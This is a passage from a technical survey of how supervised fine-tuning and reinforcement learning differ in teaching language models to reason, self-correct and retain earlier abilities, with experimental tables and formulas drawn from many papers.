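| All except the longest fifth | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| All gpt-oss-120b solutions | 58.9 | 62.7 |

The 5.1-point gain on AIME25 amounts to about one and a half of its 30 problems, and the average gain was smaller. But the two halves also differed in the expected direction for Qwen2.5-7B, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Filtering closed about two-fifths of the average gap between the teachers, so branching probably isn't the only difference that matters.

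Removing the longest solutions made the student worse, so length alone was not the problem. Yu and colleagues cite research that found accuracy was highest at intermediate CoT lengths and fell when CoTs were very short or very long. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results show better performance on new and harder mathematics problems rather than transfer to other subjects.

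### Familiar wording and correct reasoning

The comparison of teachers varied the reasoning but kept the final answers correct. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also varied correctness. The researchers started with the human-written solutions to the competition problems in MATH. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, then wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each problem that had both correct and wrong final answers, the researchers randomly chose one solution of each kind. This gave three datasets: human solutions, correct-answer solutions and wrong-answer solutions. They used the initial training loss as a rough measure of how far each dataset was from what the student would write itself.

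They also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and wrong final answers, and mixed these with the correct-answer solutions. The student was the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The accuracies are each run's best on MATH-500.

| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17 |
| Model, correct final answer | 0.57 | 23 |
| Model, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19 |
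| 25% deliberately flawed | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

Solutions with wrong final answers thus produced a slightly better student than correct human solutions. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where Gemma-2-2B scored 29% with human solutions and 40% with wrong-answer solutions. In programming, all three students also did better with model-written programs that failed at least one test than with human-written programs.

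A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues checked ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten correct-answer solutions contained fundamentally flawed reasoning and reached the right answer by luck.

Familiar wording can outweigh some mistakes, but correctness still matters. The deliberately flawed solutions are a better test of correctness, because their starting loss is almost the same as that of the correct-answer solutions. As the share of flawed solutions rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy fell from 23% to 8%. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct-answer solutions brought the three students to between 34% and 38%, and wrong-answer solutions to between 16% and 21%.

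To isolate the effect of wording, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. But the paraphrases lowered perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for such gains. In the example they print, the paraphrase also ends with the "Final Answer" line specified in the prompt, which the human solution lacks, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

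Closeness to the student's own writing isn't enough either. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% after training on its own wrong-answer solutions, compared with 17% after training on human solutions. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score can also make small differences look more reliable than they are. For Llama-3.1-8B, wrong-answer solutions gave a higher peak on MATH-500 than human solutions (23% against 19%) but a lower average over the run (15% against 17%).

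These results help explain why DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a low loss but produced weaker students. Average loss mixes routine tokens with the few that change the direction of an argument. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained more routine tokens, while the loss on important reasoning words was fairly similar for both teachers. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) warns that selecting individual steps by low loss removes a teacher's most valuable ideas, because those are unfamiliar to the student. It instead compares teachers by how easily the student can predict each teacher's rephrasing of the problem. Developers could therefore select for familiar wording without filtering out ideas that are new to the student.

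### Equalising familiarity with a benchmark

If fine-tuning teaches the form of a task, a higher benchmark score may partly reflect familiarity with that form. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested this by giving every model practice on the benchmark before comparing them. They applied the same two stages to base models and fine-tuned models:

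- The model first practises on one labelled problem by RL, which teaches it the expected form of an answer.
- It then answers the benchmark questions 32 times each, and RL rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer. This stage uses no correct answers.

Suppose a model answers a question 32 times, giving 12 in 20 responses, 15 in eight and 9 in four. The 20 responses with 12 earn the reward, even if 12 is wrong. Rewarding the most common answer works when the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake, but it can reinforce a common mistake.

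Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores about 27 points higher on average than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. The base Llama-3.2-3B model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 before the practice and 40.5% afterwards. A version fine-tuned with RL led this base model by 49.4 points before the practice and 5.75 afterwards.

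The improvement did not depend on training on the test questions. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a sample and found nearly the same scores on both halves. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

The practice is RL training, however, so it could teach the base models some of what the other models had learned earlier. Even so, the base models needed only one labelled problem and their own answers to catch up, so they must already have had most of the required ability or been close to it. Because most of the fine-tuned models in the comparison had learned through RL, the results are weaker evidence about SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a strong teacher's solutions, kept a consistent lead after the practice, so reference solutions can teach more than the form of a task.

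An SFT score can also depend heavily on the source of the solutions. Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 solutions from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points between datasets. Differences in solution length may explain some of this gap, because the evaluation cut responses off after 3,072 tokens, which would penalise a model that had learned to write long CoTs.

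### When a copied style does harm

Learning a format is useful when software has to read the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that needed SFT before RL because its output wasn't yet well-formed enough to grade. Chu and colleagues had the same problem with the card game. In such cases, SFT lets the model use an ability or develop it further.

Copying a style does harm when it replaces work the model needs to do. An unfamiliar closing phrase adds only a few tokens, but a habit of proposing idea after idea can leave no room to work any of them out. A required format can also be too hard for a small model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter model struggled to learn from solutions in one such format, and warns that imitation can then become superficial.

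Training can emphasise style even when the student writes its own training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher gives feedback on each token. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that this feedback was about 3.5 times as strong on style-related tokens as on mathematical ones. A filter meant to select useful feedback weakened the feedback on both kinds of token, but the ratio was still 3.7.

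Giving the versions of a model from before and after SFT equal practice on an out-of-domain benchmark would help separate a changed answer format from a real loss of ability. If their scores became equal, the model probably kept the ability and lost only the habit of answering in the required format. Wang and Heckel's method would not suit programming tests, though, because agreement between sampled programs is a poor guide to whether they are correct.

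## Why correct solutions do not teach error correction

Most reference solutions contain no mistakes. During SFT on these solutions, the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, so it only practises continuing correct work. When it later solves a problem alone, it continues from its own earlier tokens, some of which may be wrong, and its training included no examples of what to write after a mistake.

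Researchers often describe this in terms of states. A state is all the information the model has when it chooses its next step, which for a mathematics problem is the question and the text so far. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that SFT works efficiently when the states in the dataset resemble those the model reaches on its own, and can become brittle when they don't. Researchers usually call this mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the intrinsic limits of SFT.

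### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of its steps and a single error ruins the answer. The chance that a 100-step solution contains no error is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

For 10 steps the chance is about 90%, and for 1,000 steps it is about one in 23,000.

If the model can repair half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing a 100-step solution correctly rises to 61%. If it can repair nine in ten, the chance is 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors often aren't, but they show why recovery matters more as solutions get longer.

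The same problem arises in imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert, such as a car that learns from a human driver. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a task with $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

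$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any step, and the other because, after that mistake, it may be in states the expert never visited and do badly on all the remaining steps. A learner that has an error rate of 0.1% per step and never recovers makes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

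The bound describes the worst case, and it fits mathematical problems only loosely. It counts every departure from the expert as an error, although a problem usually has many valid next steps. It also adds up a penalty for every bad step. If only the final answer matters, the chance that an error makes it wrong is at most $T\epsilon$, which grows linearly with the solution's length rather than quadratically.

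Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels the states that the learner reached with the right action for each, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

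$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error any single policy could achieve on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ limits how much one wrong action adds to the expert's remaining cost. If an expert driver can steer back onto the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length $T$, but if the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

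DAgger needs an expert who can advise in any state. A set of reference solutions can't do this, but a stronger model can, and on-policy distillation uses one in much this way. Intervention Training, the method in *InT*, uses a reference solution to correct a single step of the model's own attempt. DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the training procedure's average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The standard proofs that simple retraining on all the data achieves this require a convex loss, and the loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters.

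### Shortest paths and dead ends

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyses how a model learns to backtrack, which is a simple form of recovery. The model moves around a graph in which $W$ branches lead from a fork to different end points. Each branch contains $K$ pairs of nodes, and $L$ parallel edges join the two nodes in each pair. The model must reach a given end point, but it chooses each move based only on the edge it has just crossed. It therefore can't tell which branch is right and has to turn back whenever it reaches the wrong end point.

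For SFT, Wei and Kim used only shortest paths, which never turn back. When a model is returning from a dead end and has just crossed one of the pairs backwards, it can take one edge further back or any of $L$ edges forwards again. Before fine-tuning, it chooses evenly among these edges, so it continues back with probability $1/(L+1)$. SFT leaves this probability unchanged because the shortest paths never include this choice. However, SFT makes the model almost certain to continue whenever it is going forwards, so a single turn forwards almost always takes it all the way back to the dead end. With five parallel edges and three pairs, its chance of reaching the fork without turning forwards is below one in 200.

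Wei and Kim prove that the expected search time grows as $WL^K$ after SFT but only as $WK$ after RL. With five edges ($L = 5$) and ten pairs ($K = 10$), $L^K$ is nearly ten million. RL rewards reaching the target and penalises each step, so it favours quick retreats even though no example shows one. Supervised training on the RL model's paths, including its retreats, also teaches a base model to search efficiently. In this setting, SFT therefore fails because of the paths used for training, not because of the supervised loss.

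Like Wang and colleagues' analysis of path-finding, the proof treats the model as a lookup table, so practice at going forwards can't make it better at going back. Real language models don't have that limitation, and they have seen people correct themselves in their pretraining text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a small transformer instead in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that RL can teach it to search a hidden tree and back out of failed branches when it is rewarded only for finding the goal. Training on trees one and two levels deep was enough for it to search deeper ones. They give no corresponding result for SFT, so their proof doesn't show that demonstrations would have failed.

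Larger models show a similar difference. *BODHI* (2026) placed models in about 2,500 dead ends, where they could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. Qwen3-8B gave the reversal an average probability of 0.7% after distillation and 15.4% after RL. For SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 6.5% and 16.9%. Even after RL, both models were far more likely to do something else than to turn back.

*Reach or Solve?* (2026) tested whether SFT only leads agents into worse states or also makes them worse at continuing from a given state. An SFT agent and an RL agent each continued from exact copies of 115 partly completed tasks, with two actions left. The SFT agent finished 56.5% and the RL agent 95.7%. In one task, the agent was holding a pencil it had to put away. The SFT agent used its first action to look around, while the RL agent walked to a shelf and put the pencil there.

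The SFT agent succeeded less often from states that SFT had produced (43.8%) than from states that RL had produced (58.6%). Exposure bias would lead to this difference, but judging by the percentages, only 16 of the 115 states came from SFT, too few to support a conclusion. More importantly, the SFT agent also failed from many states that the RL agent had reached and could finish from, so unfamiliar states caused by the SFT agent's own mistakes can't explain the whole gap between the two agents.

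### Adding failed attempts to the data

If polished solutions leave out recovery, developers could add examples of it. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search, Fail, Recover*, using only supervised training. Their method, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions and then has it explore. A program checks each step. When a branch fails, the software creates a training example in which the model returns to the point where the branch began. The model trains on these examples and on successful steps, then explores again.

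The clearest test used a hidden graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current node. A legal move can lead to a dead end several steps later. Beresnev and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 300 graphs and also tested Qwen3-4B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For Sudoku, they also trained a fresh model once on all the data the method had collected.

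| Task | Correct solutions only | Fresh model, collected data | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8 | not reported | 76.5 |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 69 | 82 |
| Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48 | 56 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | 29.4 | not reported | 50.4 |

The shortest correct paths in the hidden-graph data averaged five steps. The model trained only on correct paths averaged 24 steps and backtracked about once every two problems, while the model trained with the full method averaged 11 steps and backtracked about twice per problem. The fresh Sudoku models did better than those trained on correct solutions but worse than those trained with the full method, so repeated practice on the model's current mistakes probably helped, which is consistent with the reasoning behind DAgger.

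Backtracking doesn't explain all of these gains. In Blocksworld, only a little over 11% of the problems that only the full method solved involved helpful backtracking. The model also gets help that it wouldn't have in an ordinary chain of thought, because the software deletes a failed branch when the model backtracks and can insert a note about why the branch failed. Training the Sudoku model on the failed branches three times instead of once made it more accurate at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved.

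A model can also learn to imitate corrections without learning to check its work. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) found that transformers trained on search records can use clues in the search history to predict when to backtrack, instead of checking whether the current state is still valid. These clues may become unreliable when a search unfolds differently from those in the training data.

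### Other mistakes than the model's own

The best-known early attempt to teach correction in mathematics ran into both problems. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem from MATH. Before the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there was one. To do well, the model had to fix wrong answers without spoiling correct ones.

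They tried two kinds of supervised data, both from the model's own samples. STaR, an existing method, kept pairs of attempts in which the model had corrected itself. Pair-SFT matched a wrong solution with a separately sampled correct one. They also made versions that included pairs of correct attempts, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. Their own method, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of all test problems.

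| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then fixed | Correct, then spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training mostly taught the model not to change its answers. Many second attempts contained trivial edits or none, and the Pair-SFT model with correct pairs never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. On these tests, that was an improvement over the original model, which made three correct answers wrong for each wrong answer it fixed, but the model still hadn't learned to correct its mistakes.

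The other failure appeared when the model's first attempts changed during training. Pair-SFT made the model better at correcting a fixed set of wrong solutions from the original model, but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote itself. The same contrast appeared in programming. The Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of wrong programs written by another Google model, PaLM 2, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. On HumanEval, where each model revised its own programs, Pair-SFT's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% between attempts, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

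Ordinary RL that rewarded only the second attempt let the model practise on its current mistakes, but the model still learned to repeat its first answer. If the model can learn to get the training problems right at once, a second attempt that changes nothing earns just as much reward as a successful correction. SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. The first also rewards only the second attempt, but it uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

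$$r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, as an example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, two correct answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0 and spoiling a correct answer earns −1. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. Replacing RL with STaR in the second stage also reduced it to 2.2.

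Even SCoRe fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. Pair-SFT fixed about 11%, so most of SCoRe's 10-point lead on the second attempt came from better first attempts and from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) later found that the recipe depends on the model's existing ability to revise. When they applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, the reward fell to zero in the first stage. When this model's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. Cho and colleagues suggest that, because the two programs were so similar, the penalty on changing the first also prevented changes to the second. Training stayed stable after they had used SFT to make the model write two different programs, which supports this explanation. They then replaced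 the penalty with a reward for the share of tests each program passed, so that partial improvements also counted.

RL can also be slow when successful recoveries are rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) includes a navigation task in which an agent started in a misleading corridor and had to turn back to find the best route. Rewarded only for reaching the goal, the agent learned little until it recovered by accident. The paper's method also trains the model to imitate short repairs it has generated itself, which gives it supervised examples of recovery in its own wording.

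### Writing a solution and deciding to revise it

A model can write "let me check" and then repeat the same mistake. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this by separating two skills: writing a candidate solution, which they call sampling, and deciding whether to accept it or try again. They argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improves sampling but does little to improve the decision, while reinforcement learning (RL) improves both.

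One argument is that RL and SFT assign credit differently. RL applies one weight, based on the final result, to the whole response, so a good decision to retry gets the same credit as the calculation that follows. SFT adds up a loss over tokens. A candidate solution may have hundreds of tokens and the decision to retry only a few, so the solution contributes most of the loss.

The SFT and RL updates both add up over tokens, so the summing doesn't quite establish a difference between them. Zhao and colleagues prove the imbalance for a KL penalty during RL and extend it to SFT by analogy. A simpler difference is that only RL directly penalises responses that stop at a wrong answer.

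They tested the hypothesis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training problems were products of a four-digit number and a five-digit number, in either order, and each test had 100 problems with factors of other lengths. Only one of the two SFT datasets included checking and retrying. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of digits in each factor.

| Training | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
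|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT without retries | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with retries | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

SFT with retries matched RL until one factor was longer than any in training. To find out why it then fell behind, Zhao and colleagues estimated three probabilities: that an attempt is correct ($p_s$), that the model accepts a correct answer ($p_C$), and that it rejects a wrong one ($p_W$). If the model can retry without limit and each attempt has the same chance of success, its accuracy is

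$$\frac{p_s\,p_C}{1-p_s(1-p_C)-(1-p_s)\,p_W}$$

Suppose half of all attempts are correct and the model always accepts a correct answer. Of the answers it accepts, 50% are correct if it never rejects wrong answers, 67% if it rejects half of them and 91% if it rejects nine in ten.

Both models nearly always accepted correct answers. On the longest problems, the RL model still rejected about 40–60% of wrong ones, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell towards zero. This supports the hypothesis, but the SFT model's first attempts also got worse faster. The SFT model solved only 4% of the 3×7 problems, and since it seldom rejected a correct answer, its first attempts can't have been right much more often than that. On 3×9 problems, the RL model got somewhat under 20% of its first attempts right. With round values of 20% for $p_s$ and 50% for $p_W$, the formula gives an accuracy of 33%, close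 to the 34% observed. Without retries, the RL model would still have scored up to 20%, compared with zero for the SFT model, so better decisions about which answers to reject explain only part of its lead.

*First Try Matters* (2025) varied the share of successful corrections in SFT data from 0% to 100%. The chance that a model corrected a wrong answer stayed at 5–6% for Llama-3.1-8B and around 4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on solutions with the most reflection raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on those with the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

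### Correction habits that carried over to mathematics

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, reached a more favourable result for SFT. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. For example, a model may correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but leave the statement alone when it appears in its own reply. Tsui measures this with a "blind spot":

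$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could often fix an error but didn't start to when it was in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

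Models may not learn to correct errors because their training data contains few corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in public datasets. The median response contained none in five common SFT datasets, 30 in one collection of solutions by reasoning models, and 170 in another.

To test this directly, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The blind spot fell by 76% on average across three tests: trivial questions, school word problems (GSM8K) and mathematical solutions containing real model errors (PRM800K).

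| Test | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy after, user's error (%) | Accuracy after, model's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.829 | 0.088 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.971 | 0.347 | 55.6 | 36.3 |
| PRM800K | 0.889 | 0.212 | 29.5 | 23.2 |

The ratio improved mainly because the model got better at correcting its own errors, though a ratio like this can also improve when a model gets worse at correcting the user's. A blind spot of 0.971 means that accuracy on GSM8K after the model's own error was at most 2.9% before training, and it rose to 36.3%. SFT therefore taught a habit of correction that transferred to mathematics. Ren and colleagues found similar transfer from worked attempts at Countdown.

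McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a limit to such training in the same Llama model. They wrote examples that begin with an off-topic answer, followed by an admission of the mistake and a return to the question, and trained the model only on the correction. They then tested the model while altering its activations to push it towards an unrelated topic. The more correction examples it had trained on, the more often it restarted its answer, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

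The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Tsui inserted one error and let the model continue normally, whereas McKenzie and colleagues kept pushing the model off-topic during its recovery attempts. In their separate test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about 95% of corrections succeeded once the pushing stopped, compared with about 50% while it continued. The steady success rate may therefore be due to the pushing rather than a limit of SFT. They also tried only one training recipe, which included no practice under such pushing.

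Both results fit the idea that SFT can teach a model to start a correction, but that the correction's success depends on whether the model can find and fix the error. The models could often fix the errors that Tsui inserted. When the errors were the models' own, the models reached the right answer only 4.3–10.8% of the time, even when the error appeared in a user's message, so a habit of rechecking would probably have corrected few of those answers.

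## How fine-tuning erases earlier abilities

SFT can also cause catastrophic forgetting of abilities unrelated to the training task, while RL on the same questions usually does much less damage. Two research groups attribute the difference to the fact that RL trains on the model's own current answers, which keeps training close to what the model already does. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't account for why a change on one task should harm another.

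### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three separate tasks: mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA-7B, to pick up a can in a simulator. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o those for chemistry, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. For RL, they used the same prompts, a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

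How much a model forgets depends on how hard it is trained, so one SFT run and one RL run would make a poor comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. At each level of accuracy on the new task, they compared the SFT and RL models that had kept the most of their earlier ability.

With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial drops in those scores. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did less damage at moderate accuracy, but the old scores fell quickly as new-task accuracy approached its highest levels. Chemistry runs with 7B and 14B models started from higher scores and showed the same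 trade-off.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for changes deeper than answer format by comparing models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. Their measure equals 1 when the pattern of similarities between paragraphs is unchanged. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, it was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the format, although a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability.

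### A small task with many correct answers

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than are practical with large models, so they designed ParityMNIST. In this task, a small three-layer network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a clothing-recognition task. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

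One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

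$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

When the researchers plotted forgetting against this quantity, the SFT and RL models fell on the same curve. Models trained on either of the two SFT datasets also fell on this curve, although the datasets led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The table gives the $R^2$ of quadratic fits for several candidate predictors.

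| Change between base and trained network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, based on absolute differences in probability | 0.80 |
| Weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

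Sparse weight updates don't seem to explain why RL forgets less. RL appeared to change only a few weights because bfloat16, a low-precision number format, rounds very small updates away. When tested with a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the model and performed just as well.

These fits are correlations, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the KL directly. They built an "oracle" dataset whose labels were always correct and as close as possible to the base model's own answers, so the correct labels in effect kept the proportions the base model already gave them. SFT on this dataset caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL on both tasks. Training with the SFT loss can therefore preserve old abilities, at least in this small network, if the training answers require little change to the model.

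### On-policy data or negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out whether RL's on-policy data or its use of wrong answers protects old abilities.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed outside dataset | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO, the usual RL method, compares each answer with the others in its group. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct outside answer to a wrong one.

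1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much as SFT. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence. The difference in forgetting therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples, although this test covers only one task and one model size.

### Why RL tends to find a nearby solution

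Suppose a base model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and that A and B are both correct. Any policy that only gives answers A or B scores 100%, but some of these policies are much further from the base model than others.

If the model drops C and keeps A and B in proportion, A rises to 83% and B to 17%. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1/0.6, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 0.51$$

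in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If every reference solution gives B, SFT pushes the model towards always answering B, which costs

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$$

RL has no reason to prefer B. It samples A five times as often and rewards both answers equally.

Shenfeld and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They first show that sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the closest distribution to that model, in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, among all those that are always correct. RL in effect repeats two steps: it shifts weight to the correct samples, then fits the model to the result. In the limit, the theorem states, this leads to

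$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that always earn the reward and $\Pi$ is the set the model can represent.

The theorem assumes a single choice from a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and at least one representable policy that is always correct. The representable policies must form an exponential family in which every answer has nonzero probability. Each fitting step must be exact, or the errors across all steps must sum to a finite value.

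Neural networks generally don't satisfy the condition on the family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Taken literally, the assumptions also conflict, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong. The theorem makes more sense as a description of a limit that training approaches.

The assumption about exact fitting also matters, because real training takes small gradient steps. At each step, the push on an answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example, the average reward is 0.6, so A gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B gets only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If training adjusts the three logits directly, A's lead over B keeps growing and the model moves towards always answering A. That is a change of 0.69 nats, above the minimum but still far below 2.30.

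The KL divergence in the theorem, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, also runs in the opposite direction from the best predictor of forgetting, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The second divergence is infinite for any policy that never answers C, because the base model sometimes does. The table's values for it therefore assume that the policy keeps a 1% probability on each answer it would otherwise drop.

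| Policy after training | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with 1% left |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in proportion | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| Nearly always A | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Nearly always B | 2.30 | 3.20 |

Both directions rank the three policies in the same order here, and both predicted forgetting well in ParityMNIST (0.93 and 0.96). The mismatch may therefore matter little in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the quantity in the forgetting law.

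### How well KL predicts forgetting elsewhere

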